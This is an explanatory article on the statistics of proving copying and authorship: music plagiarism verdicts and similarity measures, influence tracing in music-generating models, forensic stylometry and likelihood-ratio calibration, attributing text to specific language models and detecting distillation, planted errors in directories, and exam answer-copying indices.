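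The 2023 study is the largest in this series and tested people as well as programs, as the 2020 study had done with 20 participants. Yuan and colleagues used 40 cases decided between 1915 and 2018 in seven jurisdictions, 30 of them in the United States. Courts had found infringement in 18 of the 40. The researchers cut out the disputed passages, which last 25 seconds on average, and made three versions: the original recording, the melody alone on a computer piano, and the lyrics as text. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the recordings, and 23 heard the bare melodies and read the lyrics. All of them read instructions adapted from real jury instructions, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and said whether the second song infringed the first.

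The full recordings produced the best agreement with the courts, at 83%. The researchers had expected the bare melodies to do best, because judges have traditionally stressed melody. Percent melodic identity reached 75% agreement and Musly 68%, while the lyrics alone did no better than chance.

| Test | Verdicts matched | Always guessing the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, rarity-weighted measure | 18 of 20 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
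| 2018, percent melodic identity | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 2020, percent melodic identity | 12 of 17 (71%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| 2023, percent melodic identity | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| 2023, listeners with full recordings | 33 of 40 (83%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The right-hand column matters because a program that answered "no infringement" to all 40 cases, without hearing a note, would score 55%.

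### What 83% and 75% are worth

Individual listeners who heard the full recordings agreed with the courts 57.9% of the time on average, barely better than always saying no, and most of them usually did say no. The 83% figure comes from pooling 28 listeners' answers for each case and then choosing the cut-off that best separates the cases plaintiffs won from the ones they lost. The infringing songs tended to get higher similarity ratings, so the listeners did hear something relevant. But an individual juror has neither pooled ratings nor a cut-off based on known verdicts, so the 83% doesn't measure how often a juror would be right.

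The researchers chose the program's cut-off, 44.6%, in the same way. With cut-offs from the two earlier studies, percent melodic identity matches 27 or 28 of the 40 verdicts instead of 30, and even those studies included some of the same cases. The 2009 result has this weakness to a greater degree, because Müllensiefen and Pendzich compared several measures, each at its best cut-off, and 18 of 20 is the score of the measure that did best.

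The samples are also small. A 95% confidence interval around 30 out of 40 runs from about 60% to 86%, so the program may be only slightly better than always predicting no. Listeners beat the program by three cases. The rarity-weighted measure beat percent melodic identity by two cases, too few to show that weighting helps.

At its best cut-off, percent melodic identity flagged 14 of the 18 infringing pairs and 6 of the 22 others. A flag was therefore about 2.9 times as likely in a case that the plaintiff won, which makes it weak evidence even of the verdict. The cut-off is also close to scores that chance can produce. In the suit over "Blurred Lines", the phrase that the Gaye family's expert emphasised scores 45% against its counterpart in Marvin Gaye's song, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that random melodies from the same scales would score at least as high about one time in five. Because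 the jury found infringement, this flag counts as a correct result, even though the match is unremarkable by the program's own baseline.

These figures concern verdicts rather than copying itself. Copying is hardly in doubt in at least one of the 40 cases, where the melodies of two Japanese songs, "Hachigatsu no Rainy" and "M.A.K.E.", are 100% identical, and the second songwriter's publisher admitted the infringement and fired him. Cases this clear seldom reach a judgment, and this one settled. The sample also leaves out disputes over material shared with public domain works, where a common source is the likely explanation. The 75% is therefore almost no evidence of whether the program can tell copying from a common source.

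### Two cases that similarity cannot settle

The plaintiffs lost in *Selle v. Gibb* and in *Repp v. Webber*, a dispute over Andrew Lloyd Webber's "Phantom Song", even though the melodies in each case are remarkably alike. Yuan and colleagues attribute both losses to lack of access, since the defendants were very unlikely to have known the earlier songs.

A program that receives only two melodies can't take access into account. If "Let It End" had been a hit in 1975 and the Bee Gees had shared a stage with Selle's band and heard the song every night for a month, the case for copying would be much stronger. The notes would be the same, though, so any measure of similarity would give the same score. Raising the cut-off until the real pair passes as independent would also clear the Bee Gees in this hypothetical case. A better measure of melody would not fix this, because access affects the prior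 odds of copying and not the score.

In these studies a program that flags Selle's pair also counts as wrong, although nobody knows whether it is.

Two recordings can be similar by one measure and not by another. Listeners rated the similarity of "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord" below 2 out of 5, but percent melodic identity showed that more than half the notes were identical. The judge found infringement, in agreement with the melodic measure. In another case, a drug advertisement and an earlier recording had nearly identical drum patterns and no melody. The judge dismissed the claim because such a common rhythm could easily have arisen independently. Listeners are also influenced by features that ought not to matter. In a 2011 experiment by Lund, they changed their minds about infringement when the tempo or instruments changed and the melody stayed the same.

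### Measures that learn from examples

Newer programs work directly on recordings and learn from examples what to compare. A neural network turns a few seconds of audio into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings similar for versions of the same tune and dissimilar for different tunes.

For *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) made their own examples from 1,568 songs. They produced three variants of each song by swapping instruments, muting tracks, splitting notes and changing the key and speed, while trying to preserve the melody. On songs held back from training, their model recognised virtually all the variants and wrongly flagged about 6% of random pairs, for an accuracy of 97%.

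Lu and colleagues know which of their pairs derive from the same song, which no study of verdicts can establish. But random pairs are a very easy baseline. In the 2020 study, listeners were almost always right about random pairings but agreed with the courts on only 50–60% of the disputed ones. An accused songwriter needs a comparison with independent songs in the same style. The model may also be using more than melody, since the variants resemble each other in texture as well. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested it on real plagiarism cases.

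In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 70 real plagiarism accusations. They fed clips to three AI music generators to produce disguised versions, and also changed the pitch or speed of many clips. For most of the pairs that were not copies, they chose clips that an existing program, CLEWS, placed close together. They compared a cut-off on the total distance between two embeddings with a classifier that also uses many of the coordinates separately.

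| Kind of copy | Found by distance cut-off | Found by classifier | Share of classifier's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged plagiarism by people | 30.6% | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| AI version | 15.0% | 56.5% | 75.1% |
| AI version with pitch or speed changed | 10.3% | 50.0% | 72.0% |

The copying in the AI rows is certain because the generator received the original clip as input. In the top row, an accusation counts as plagiarism, so the 86.5% measures agreement with the accusers.

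Even a test with hard examples can be flawed. An early version of the classifier used five simple indicators of whether the clips contained singing. Using those indicators alone, with no information about the tune, gave a higher combined score (0.836) than the finished classifier achieved (0.803), because they revealed how the researchers had made each clip. Koutsikos and colleagues noticed this and removed the indicators.

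The last column of the table also depends on how common copies are, and about a third of the pairs in this benchmark are copies. The overall results imply that the classifier flags roughly 6% of the pairs that aren't copies. At that rate, if only one pair in 1,000 were a copy, about 1% of the pairs it flagged would be copies. Ordinary pairs should cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult ones, but Koutsikos and colleagues sensibly recommend using the classifier to find cases for an expert to review, not to decide them.

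*SSIMuse (2025)* treats written notes as a picture and compares them using an adapted measure of image similarity. The method needs no training, and in controlled tests it detected exact copies and copies stretched in time.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean company Neutune, reports a test of four detectors on the output of a music generator. The team generated 994 instrumental parts and used the detectors to search the generator's training data for close matches. Three of the authors listened to the 171 parts that at least one detector had flagged, and confirmed 32 reproductions. Neutune's own detector had caught 29 of these, along with 30 false alarms. CLAP, a widely used general-purpose audio embedding, had caught one. Nobody listened to the parts that none of the detectors flagged, so the true miss rates are unknown.

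In 31 of the 32 reproductions, the training data contained a second copy of the recording that the generator had received as its prompt. Even a perfect detector of resemblance couldn't determine whether the music came from the prompt or from memory, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people can't tell by listening.

This leaves open what people are responding to when they hear plagiarism. In *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, Hwang and Hwang (2024) have so far published only a plan for a study of this question. They would alter the melody, rhythm and chords of five short piano pieces by set amounts and ask listeners which results sound plagiarised, so they would know exactly how much each version took from the original.

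### Does similarity show which songs influenced a model?

No court could have the Bee Gees live their lives again without Selle's song and see what they wrote. Researchers can do nearly that with a music-generating model, by removing a song from the training data and training the model again. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, define the influence of a training piece m on a generated piece g as

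influence = log P(g | model trained on everything) − log P(g | model trained without m)

If the influence is positive, training on m made g more likely.

Retraining once for every song would take far too much computation, so Deng and colleagues removed random subsets of songs instead. They then measured how well different scores predicted the effect on 500 pieces generated by a model trained on 28,000 pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, percent melodic identity scored 0.068, and two learned similarity measures, MERT and CLAP, scored 0.016 and 0.014. The best of the methods for estimating influence, which compare how the training piece and the generated piece would each change the model's weights, scored 0.410.

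So the measure that matched three-quarters of the verdicts is nearly useless for predicting influence in general, although the few most influential training pieces were noticeably more similar to the output than the rest. Listeners' similarity ratings showed much the same pattern. But some pieces that sounded similar had a negative influence, meaning that the model would have been more likely to produce the output without them. Others sounded nothing like the output and still influenced it. When Deng and colleagues removed these dissimilar but influential pieces and retrained the model, its likelihood of generating the music fell by more than when they removed pieces at random.

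Similarity can still be evidence that a model copied a song. Influence is much broader than copying. A song can help a model learn how chords usually follow one another, and so affect thousands of outputs, without the model drawing on that song in particular for any of them. If one song did supply most of an output, the two would probably sound alike, and the agreement at the top of the ranking fits that. Similarity can therefore help find copied songs, even though it is a very poor way to divide royalties among everyone whose music contributed.

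Estimates of influence need a baseline too. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) found that some methods list nearly the same training songs whatever the model has generated. A song that tops the list for every output is weak evidence of influence on any one of them, just as a chord progression used in every ballad is weak evidence of copying. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts each training segment's average score across all outputs, and then its average across groups of related outputs, to isolate the part specific to one output. The part common to all outputs accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and method, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

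They checked the specific part by deleting training data. For each of 12 prompts, they retrained the model without the 3,000 highest-scoring training segments and compared it with a model retrained without 3,000 random segments. In all four models they tested, removing the highest-scoring segments lowered the probability of the music generated from the chosen prompt more, on average, than that of other music in the same group. This is good evidence that the scores reflect some influence on particular outputs. But 3,000 segments were a tenth of the training data, so the experiment cannot show that any output came from a particular song.

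Tracing the influence of a piece of music is easier when it is in the prompt, because researchers can replace it without retraining the model. Kim and colleagues replaced the recording that was meant to set the timbre of a generated part and kept the other input fixed. The part's timbre similarity to the old recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64, and its similarity to the new one rose from 0.63 to 0.89. Unrelated clips score 0.66 on the same scale.

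## Shared wording and writing style in texts of known authorship

Music trials couldn't supply error rates because nobody knew for certain who had copied. An email account or a blog, however, usually has one known owner, so researchers can hide the names on thousands of texts, use a method to identify who wrote each one, and count the mistakes.

Most of these experiments test authorship rather than copying. Plagiarism analysis tests whether one text derives from another, whereas stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, tests whether the same person wrote both. Either can be true without the other. If a student pastes a page of Orwell into an essay, the page derives from Orwell's, and a good test of style will attribute it to Orwell rather than the student. Orwell's essays on tea and on the Spanish Civil War may share a style, but neither derives from the other.

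### Uniqueness of utterance

The usual argument for derivation starts from a principle linguists call uniqueness of utterance. Two people writing about the same thing will choose overlapping but different words, and so will one person writing about it twice. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, concludes that the more wording two texts share, the more likely it is that one derives from the other or that both derive from a third.

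Coulthard's first example is a set of student essays that Johnson analysed in 1997. Three of them, on teaching and Britain's multi-racial history, looked suspiciously alike. Two had whole phrases in common, but the third shared no run of more than three words with either, so a search for lifted passages would have missed it. Johnson counted 72 distinct content words that all three essays used in their first 500 words. Three other essays from the same batch, by students who had not colluded, shared only 13 such words, most of them central to the topic.

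The 13 is a baseline that already allows for the assignment as a common source, because the students were answering the same question in the same class. But it comes from only three essays, which are too few to show how often innocent students would reach 30 or 40. Coulthard mentions intensive later testing but gives no error rate, only the statement "I know of no cases of error". That is weak reassurance, since a wrongly accused student may have no way to prove the error.

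Later work by Woolls put more weight on words that each text uses only once. The topic explains why two essays on volcanoes both use "lava" a dozen times, but not why both use "grudgingly" once and "tureen" once. Coulthard calls the chance of two writers independently picking several of the same once-only words "so remote as to be discountable".

Sharing several once-only words isn't enough to show copying without a count of how many words could have matched. Suppose 200 words appear only once in an essay, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing exactly once in an independent essay on the same subject. On average, four will match by chance, so five matches are unremarkable. But if five words had been chosen in advance, the chance of all five matching would be about 1 in 300 million, assuming the words were independent. They aren't quite independent, because a writer who mentions a tureen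 is also more likely to mention a ladle.

Words that occur only once in a text are good for finding its source. Coulthard describes a story by an 11-year-old girl in which a husband having tea suddenly asks about a "glorious sound which so thrills the ear". A web search for three pairs of such words from the story returned 360 pages, and the first thirteen were copies of a poem by W. H. Auden. Anyone can then compare the story with the poem directly, so the case for copying no longer depends on how unlikely the words would be in an independently written story.

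### The Bridgewater confession

A court convicted four men of the 1978 killing of Carl Bridgewater, a 13-year-old newspaper delivery boy. The convictions rested on a confession by one of the men, Patrick Molloy, who had since retracted it. Molloy said that a policeman standing behind him had told him what to say. The police produced a handwritten record of an interview that they said had taken place just before the confession. In it, Molloy gave much the same account in much the same words. Molloy said the interview had never happened.

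Stylometry would have been useless here, because the prosecution held that Molloy was the speaker in both documents. The dispute was about whether one document was derived from the other. The prosecution took the matching words as a sign that Molloy was reliably recalling the same events, and the defence took them as a sign that the police had fabricated the interview using the confession.

When Coulthard's side prepared for the appeal in 1997, a word count showed that every single word in Molloy's statement also occurred in the interview record. Coulthard had seen that much overlap only once before, when two students handed in the same essay. (The computer scored those essays as 97% alike, because one of the students couldn't spell.)

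Overlap is symmetrical, so it can't show which document came first. The officers' questions are better evidence of the order. In the record, Molloy says that the other men "were shouting at each other", and the officer asks, "Who said what?" An officer responding to that answer would more naturally ask who was shouting, but the question fits Molloy's next line, which begins "I heard Jimmy say". Elsewhere the officer asks what happened then, and Molloy replies with how he felt. The questions fit the answers that follow them better than the answers that precede them, as they would if somebody had written them to link sentences from an existing statement.

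No court ruled on this analysis, because the Crown gave up the case shortly before the hearing, after handwriting and document examiners produced new evidence.

### People forget wording, and models may not

The prosecution's argument depended on people being able to say the same thing in the same words twice. Coulthard cites experiments showing that people are bad at this. In a 1984 study by Hjelmquist, people who had taken part in a five-minute conversation could soon afterwards recall at best 5% of its wording. For a later Scottish appeal, Clifford tested recall of a single 24-word utterance, and most people could reproduce no more than 30 to 40% of it. If two long documents match word for word, whoever produced the second probably had the first to hand.

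To show that independent wording rarely coincides, Coulthard searched Google for a disputed sentence from another case, adding one word at a time. "I asked her if I could" returned 7,770 results. Adding "carry" cut them to seven, and the full sentence, which ends "her bags", returned none. Coulthard compares these figures to the probabilities that DNA experts present in court, but they measure only how rare the sentence is among all web pages. A court needs the probability that two honest accounts of a man offering to carry a woman's bags would both contain it, which must be much higher.

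People also repeat themselves when they do the same job every day. Wright (2017), in *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects*, examined the emails of Gerald Nemec, a lawyer at the energy company Enron. Nemec wrote "a clean and redlined version" 24 times and "please review and let's discuss" 23 times, counting both "let's" and "lets". Wright attributes this to habit, since a phrase that works gets easier to reuse. Uniqueness of utterance is a poor assumption for covering notes like these, though it is a fair one for accounts of a murder.

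Language models can reproduce long texts from memory, as Llama 3.1 70B did when it produced a near-exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book. A long exact match therefore doesn't show that the source was in the prompt, because the model could have memorized the words in training.

The premise about coincidence also weakens because models tend to produce predictable wording. A model can easily produce a predictable sentence it was never trained on, but it would almost never produce an equally long sentence of improbable words by chance, so length is a poor guide to rarity. Predictability explains how a model in Cooper and colleagues' experiment could reproduce many ten-token endings from articles it was never trained on.

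Models also create a new kind of common source. A model that always picks the most probable token will in principle write the same essay for everyone who gives it the same prompt, so two students who have never met could hand in identical essays. Johnson's word count would correctly show that they hadn't written independently, but it would be wrong to conclude that one copied the other.

### Naming an author from a list

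Nemec's stock phrases make copying harder to prove, but stylometry depends on such habits. Forensic linguists assume that each person has their own version of the language, called an idiolect. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, noted a growing worry in the field that the idea was too abstract to be of practical use. Wright tested the idea in a later study.

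Wright used 2.5 million words of email by 176 Enron employees. He took samples from 12 of them, hid the names, and compared each sample with the remaining emails of all 176. The measure was the Jaccard coefficient:

similarity = different word strings found in both sets / different word strings found in either set

If two sets of emails contain 8,767 two-word strings in all and share 395 of them, their score is 0.045. The method attributes the sample to the employee whose emails score highest.

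The method picked the right person in 64% of 3,000 tests, compared with about 0.6% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 20.5% for the smallest samples, which averaged between 89 and 1,317 words depending on the author, and 92.8% for the largest, which averaged between 951 and 13,436. Accuracy also depended on whose writing was tested, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how reliably the method would identify a particular suspect in a court case. It identified one man's emails 87% of the time and another's 8% of the time, and the man with the most text ranked only fifth in accuracy.

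Strings of four words worked best overall. Longer strings are more distinctive, but people repeat them less often, so a short sample may not contain any repeated ones.

A method like this always selects someone on the list, even if the real author isn't on it. In most criminal cases the question is whether one suspect wrote the text, and answering it requires some idea of how similar other people's writing would be to the text.

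### The impostors method

Koppel and Winter's impostors method, from 2014, supplies that comparison directly. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, describe how it works:

1. Collect texts that the suspect did not write, preferably of the same kind as the disputed text. These are the impostors.
2. Count how often each text uses the commonest strings of four characters, including spaces.
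3. Leave out a random portion of those strings, and check whether the disputed text is closer to the suspect's writing than to any impostor's.
4. Repeat this many times, typically 100, with a different random portion left out each time.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the suspect's writing resembles the disputed text more than other writers' does. Leaving strings out guards against chance resemblance. If the suspect's writing resembles the disputed text only because both overuse one odd spelling, the resemblance will disappear whenever that string is left out, whereas a real author's writing should resemble the text in many ways.

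The impostors are a baseline, and the result depends on choosing them well. In a 2021 study by Halvani, the method was 92% accurate on chat logs when the impostors were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors, and to 54%, barely better than chance, with business emails or academic articles. This is probably because almost any two chat logs are more similar to each other than to an academic article, so the method would pick the suspected author whether or not they wrote the text.

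Character strings also reflect subject matter. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy", so texts by two therapists could look like the work of one author.

### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, removes the subject matter from a text and then compares what is left with two sets of small language models. Like the models behind chatbots, these assign a probability to each next token, but they do so by counting short sequences in a few pages of text.

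First, a program replaces most nouns, verbs and other content words with labels for their parts of speech, and leaves function words and punctuation unchanged. For example, "The cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".

The program then builds a model of the suspect's grammar from the suspect's known writing. The model estimates each token's probability given up to nine preceding tokens in the same sentence. Kneser-Ney smoothing, a standard correction, assigns some probability to sequences that don't appear in that writing.

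For comparison, the program draws the same number of sentences at random from other people's writing and builds a model from those. It does this 100 times, although 30 turned out to be enough. Finally, it goes through the disputed text and adds up, for every token,

log [ P(token | preceding tokens, suspect's model) / P(token | preceding tokens, comparison model) ]

averaged over the comparison models.

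Suppose the suspect's model gives a semicolon a probability of 0.20 where the comparison models give it 0.05. The ratio is 4, which adds 0.60 to the score using base-10 logarithms. If the next word has a probability of 0.1 under the suspect's model and 0.2 under the others, it subtracts 0.30. The total is then 0.30, which corresponds to a ratio of 2. A phrase everybody uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing. This is the same idea as giving rare patterns more weight in a melody.

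Because the score is a sum, an analyst can also highlight the words that contributed most and show them to a jury, which few other methods allow.

### Why the raw score needs calibrating

The LambdaG score has the form of the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but its values are too large to interpret that way. A score of 4 would mean odds of 10,000 to 1, and Barlow and colleagues found many scores between 50 and 100, and one of 3,322.

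They suspect repetition is the cause. Adding up the tokens treats each one as separate evidence, the same fault that Selle's red arrows had. If a text contains ten semicolons like the one above, their ratios multiply to about a million, although they show only one habit.

It also makes the method easy to fool. Barlow and colleagues mention Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more than she did. Each semicolon would have raised the raw score.

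The standard remedy is to calibrate the score on pairs of texts by known authors, which here means shifting and rescaling it:

calibrated log likelihood ratio = a + b × score

Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the known pairs. If a is 0 and b is 0.1, a raw score of 30 becomes 3, and the analyst reports 1,000 to 1 instead of 10³⁰ to 1.

Barlow and colleagues tried to correct the score without using the known pairs. One of their corrections divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text. The other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once in that text, which shrinks the score for repetitive texts. The second correction did better than logistic regression in 45% of tests, averaged across 15 collections of text. That is impressive for such a simple rule, but they have no mathematical proof of why it works, so an analyst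 would still have to check it on texts like those in the case.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Checking calibration requires a measure that punishes overconfidence, and an ordinary error rate doesn't. A method that is wrong at 2 to 1 and a method that is wrong at a million to 1 have each made one mistake. Forensic scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ]

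A lower cost is better, and 0 is perfect. A system that always outputs 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, gets log₂(1 + 1) = 1 for every pair, so its cost is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. A system with a cost above 1 is therefore worse than one that provides no information.

A method that is right about 90% of same-author pairs and 90% of different-author pairs has a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.47 if it always reports odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, which its record justifies. If it makes the same decisions but reports odds of 1,000 to 1, its cost rises to 1.00. A method that always reported even odds, and so gave a court no information, would have the same cost.

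However, the measure does not penalize an exaggerated likelihood ratio that points to the right answer. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of blog posts by 2,287 people, with each post cut to about 1,000 characters. The best system combined three counts of characters and punctuation with two neural networks. It scored 0.325 on this measure, where lower is better, and had an error rate of 9.3% at the setting where false positives and false negatives are equally common. For one pair of posts by the same blogger, who habitually typed several commas in a row, it gave a likelihood ratio of about 10^28, more than DNA evidence typically yields. This did not worsen the system's score because the posts did share an author, but Ghatpande and colleagues call the figure implausible and a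 sign of instability. The worst misleading results were much less extreme, at about 65 to 1 for shared authorship when the posts were by different people and 250 to 1 against it when they were by the same person.

### Error rates by genre and length

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on 12 collections of English text. In each collection, half of the pairs of texts were by the same author. A false positive in the table is a pair by different authors that the method wrongly attributed to the same author. The rates come from Nini and colleagues' counts of right and wrong answers, and the costs were measured after calibration.

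| Genre | Average length of disputed text, in tokens | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 754 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | 8.1% | 7.8% | 0.30 |
| Blog posts | 882 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 0.42 |
| Enron emails | 882 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| Yelp reviews | 167 | 25.4% | 21.7% | 0.73 |
| News articles | 942 | 24.2% | 34.8% | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 18.6% | 25.0% | 0.89 |

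Authorship is easiest to recognize in chat, probably because nobody edits it. Editors had often changed the news articles before publication, and academic prose leaves less room for personal habits. Papers by the same academic were also at least eight years apart. The papers were the longest texts in the test and still among the hardest, so length doesn't make up for a formal genre.

The papers produced fewer errors than the news articles but a higher cost, which means the method overstated the strength of the evidence more for the papers. Perfect calibration would have reduced their cost to 0.64. Barlow and colleagues reduced it to 0.76 with the square-root correction.

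Within a genre, more text helps a lot. Barlow and colleagues varied the length of both the disputed text and the suspect's known writing. For work emails, with 9,500 tokens of each, both of their corrections reduced the cost to about 0.05. For tweets, the cost stayed below 0.4 even with only 500 tokens of known writing. For text messages with about 100 tokens of known writing, every version of the method had a cost above 0.9, which made the results almost worthless. Coulthard points out that many threatening letters and suicide notes are no longer than that.

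Logistic regression also needs a lot of data. It had only 40 known pairs to train on in the email tests and 60 in the tweet tests, and its cost went above 1 at some text lengths.

### When the topic or the genre changes

A method for identifying authors can score well on a test by recognising topics rather than style. If one reporter covers oil and another covers football, a program can tell their articles apart by subject alone.

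This shortcut fails on one of the 12 collections, which consists of posts by people who used two question-and-answer sites, one about statistics and one about academic life. Every same-author pair has one post from each site, and every different-author pair comes from a single site, so a method that judges authorship by topic will tend to get both kinds wrong.

LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit comments, was 81% accurate on the news articles when the content words were left in, compared with 71% for LambdaG. On the two-site posts, LUAR was 61% accurate and LambdaG 87%, so some of LUAR's success with news may come from the topics the reporters wrote about. A simpler comparison of style features, also applied to masked text, was more accurate than LambdaG on the two-site posts, at 94%.

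Comparison texts of the wrong genre reduce LambdaG's performance, though less than they reduce that of the impostors method. When Nini and colleagues judged chat logs against a background of academic papers, accuracy fell from 96% to 69%. The loss was small when they used Yelp reviews as the background for Amazon reviews. The log-likelihood-ratio cost never went above 1 in any combination, so a bad choice of background made the results uninformative on average but not misleading.

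Those tests changed only the background. In real cases, the two texts being compared may differ in genre, such as an anonymous social media post and a suspect's work emails. Ghatpande and colleagues consider such mismatches inevitable and warn that they worsen results. The error rates in the table don't cover these mismatches.

### Which model wrote it

The same techniques can identify the language model behind a text, often very accurately. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier named the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still 88.9% accurate after the researchers shuffled the words. A simpler program that counted words and pairs of words reached 85.5%, and one that used only formatting marks, such as those for headings and bullet points, reached 73.1%. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs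 Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 95.4% for computer code written by five models.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier based on embeddings distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 92% accuracy, but two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model with only 62%. Guessing would be right half the time in each comparison.

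If the errors in the five-system experiment were spread evenly, the classifier is about 134 times as likely to name system A when A wrote the text as when one of the other four did. That figure applies only if one of the five wrote the text. Like Wright's method, the classifier always picks one of its candidates, so it will attribute a text by a sixth model or a person to whichever of the five it most resembles.

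A model's style is also easier to change than a person's. A user who asks for plain paragraphs removes the bullet points that helped identify the model. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that attribution is sensitive to the prompt and to the settings that control how the model picks tokens. An investigator should therefore collect the known samples under the same conditions as the disputed text, just as a forensic linguist should compare emails with emails.

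### Shared style and distillation

Developers sometimes train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can pass on the teacher's style. So if a new model writes very much like an older one, that can suggest the new model was distilled from the older one, but it doesn't prove it.

Stylometry can show that two models write alike, but this doesn't establish that one was distilled from the other, because models can become alike in other ways. Both developers may have trained on the same public web pages or bought similar example answers from the same contractors. They may also have trained on a third model's output, either deliberately or because it was widespread on the web.

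Suppose 90% of distilled students resemble their teacher to a certain degree, but so do 60% of undistilled models that share most of their training data with the supposed teacher. That resemblance is then only 1.5 times as likely with distillation as without it. If an investigator could rule out shared data and show that only 3% of the remaining undistilled models resemble the teacher this closely, the same resemblance would be 30 times as likely with distillation as without it.

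*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) assumes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, which makes clean comparisons hard to find. For the controlled experiments, the researchers therefore distilled models themselves, mostly pairing teachers and students from different American companies, whose legal terms limit training on each other's outputs. They also cut the teachers' answers to 2,048 tokens so that a detector couldn't succeed based only on long-windedness a student had picked up from its teacher.

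According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, even models trained on identical data can develop recognisable differences, because training involves randomness. But a classifier that can tell two such models apart doesn't show how alike they are compared with a teacher model and a student trained on its outputs. To find that out, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on the same data, add the teacher's outputs for only one of them, and measure how much more that copy resembles the teacher than the other does.

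## Shared mistakes and planted markers

Two models can write alike just because they learned from the same web pages. A shared mistake seems harder to explain that way. If two pupils both date the Battle of Hastings to 1066, each of them probably knows the date, but if both write 1073, a teacher will suspect that one copied from the other.

Suppose that a copied answer always matches. On a question that 80% of pupils get right, a matching right answer is only 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as likely with copying as without it. A match on a wrong answer that 2% of pupils give is 50 times as likely. As with shared phrases and melodies, rarer matches are stronger evidence of copying. A match on a mistake that 40% of the class makes is only 2.5 times as likely with copying, so it is weaker evidence than a matching right answer to a question that hardly anyone can solve.

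### Manuscripts and telephone directories

Scholars who edit ancient texts usually have only copies of copies, and they use shared errors to work out how the copies are related and sort them into families. Two manuscripts that agree on a correct line need not be closely related, because any careful copy preserves the author's words. If both lack the same sentence, one scribe probably copied from the other's manuscript, or both worked from an older one that already lacked it. But two scribes can make some errors independently, such as when a word appears twice in a passage and each scribe's eye jumps from the first occurrence to the second, skipping everything in between.

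Publishers sometimes plant errors to catch copiers. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas telephone company, put fictitious listings in its directory for this purpose. Rural refused to let Feist Publications use its listings in a directory covering 11 telephone service areas, but Feist used them anyway. According to the 1991 *Feist* opinion, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, and four of these were fictitious.

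The other 1,305 matches are weak evidence of copying, because anyone who compiled a directory of the same towns would list the same people. But independent research would not have turned up people Rural had invented. Unlike a sentence missing from two manuscripts, the invented listings also show who copied whom. Feist had even hired staff to check the listings it took. Feist won despite the copying, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991) that an alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers was not original enough for copyright.

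### Counting identical answers in exams

Ordinary exam papers contain no planted errors, so an investigator has to estimate how many answers two innocent students would share. Wollack's omega index, introduced in 1997, does this in three steps, which Sunbul and Yormaz describe in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters* (2018).

First, a statistical model estimates how likely a student of a given ability is to choose each option on each question. The analyst then takes the supposed source's answers as fixed and finds the probability, p, that the suspect would independently choose the same option on each question. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of matches, and the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies. Finally,

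ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

On a 36-question exam where the suspect has a 55% chance of matching the source on each question, the expected number of matches is about 20 and the standard deviation is about 3. If the two students give 32 identical answers, the index is (32 − 20) / 3 = 4.0. Under a normal distribution, about 1 innocent pair in 32,000 would score at least 4.0. But a year group of 300 students contains 44,850 pairs, so anyone who checks them all should expect one or two innocent pairs to score that high.

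The index counts matches on right answers as well as wrong ones, but it keeps some of the advantage of shared mistakes because likely matches add little evidence. A match to which the model gives a 95% probability raises the observed count by 1 and the expected count by 0.95. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) also proves that, whichever questions a student copied, a higher total is always stronger evidence of copying, provided the probabilities are correct, though in practice analysts have to estimate them.

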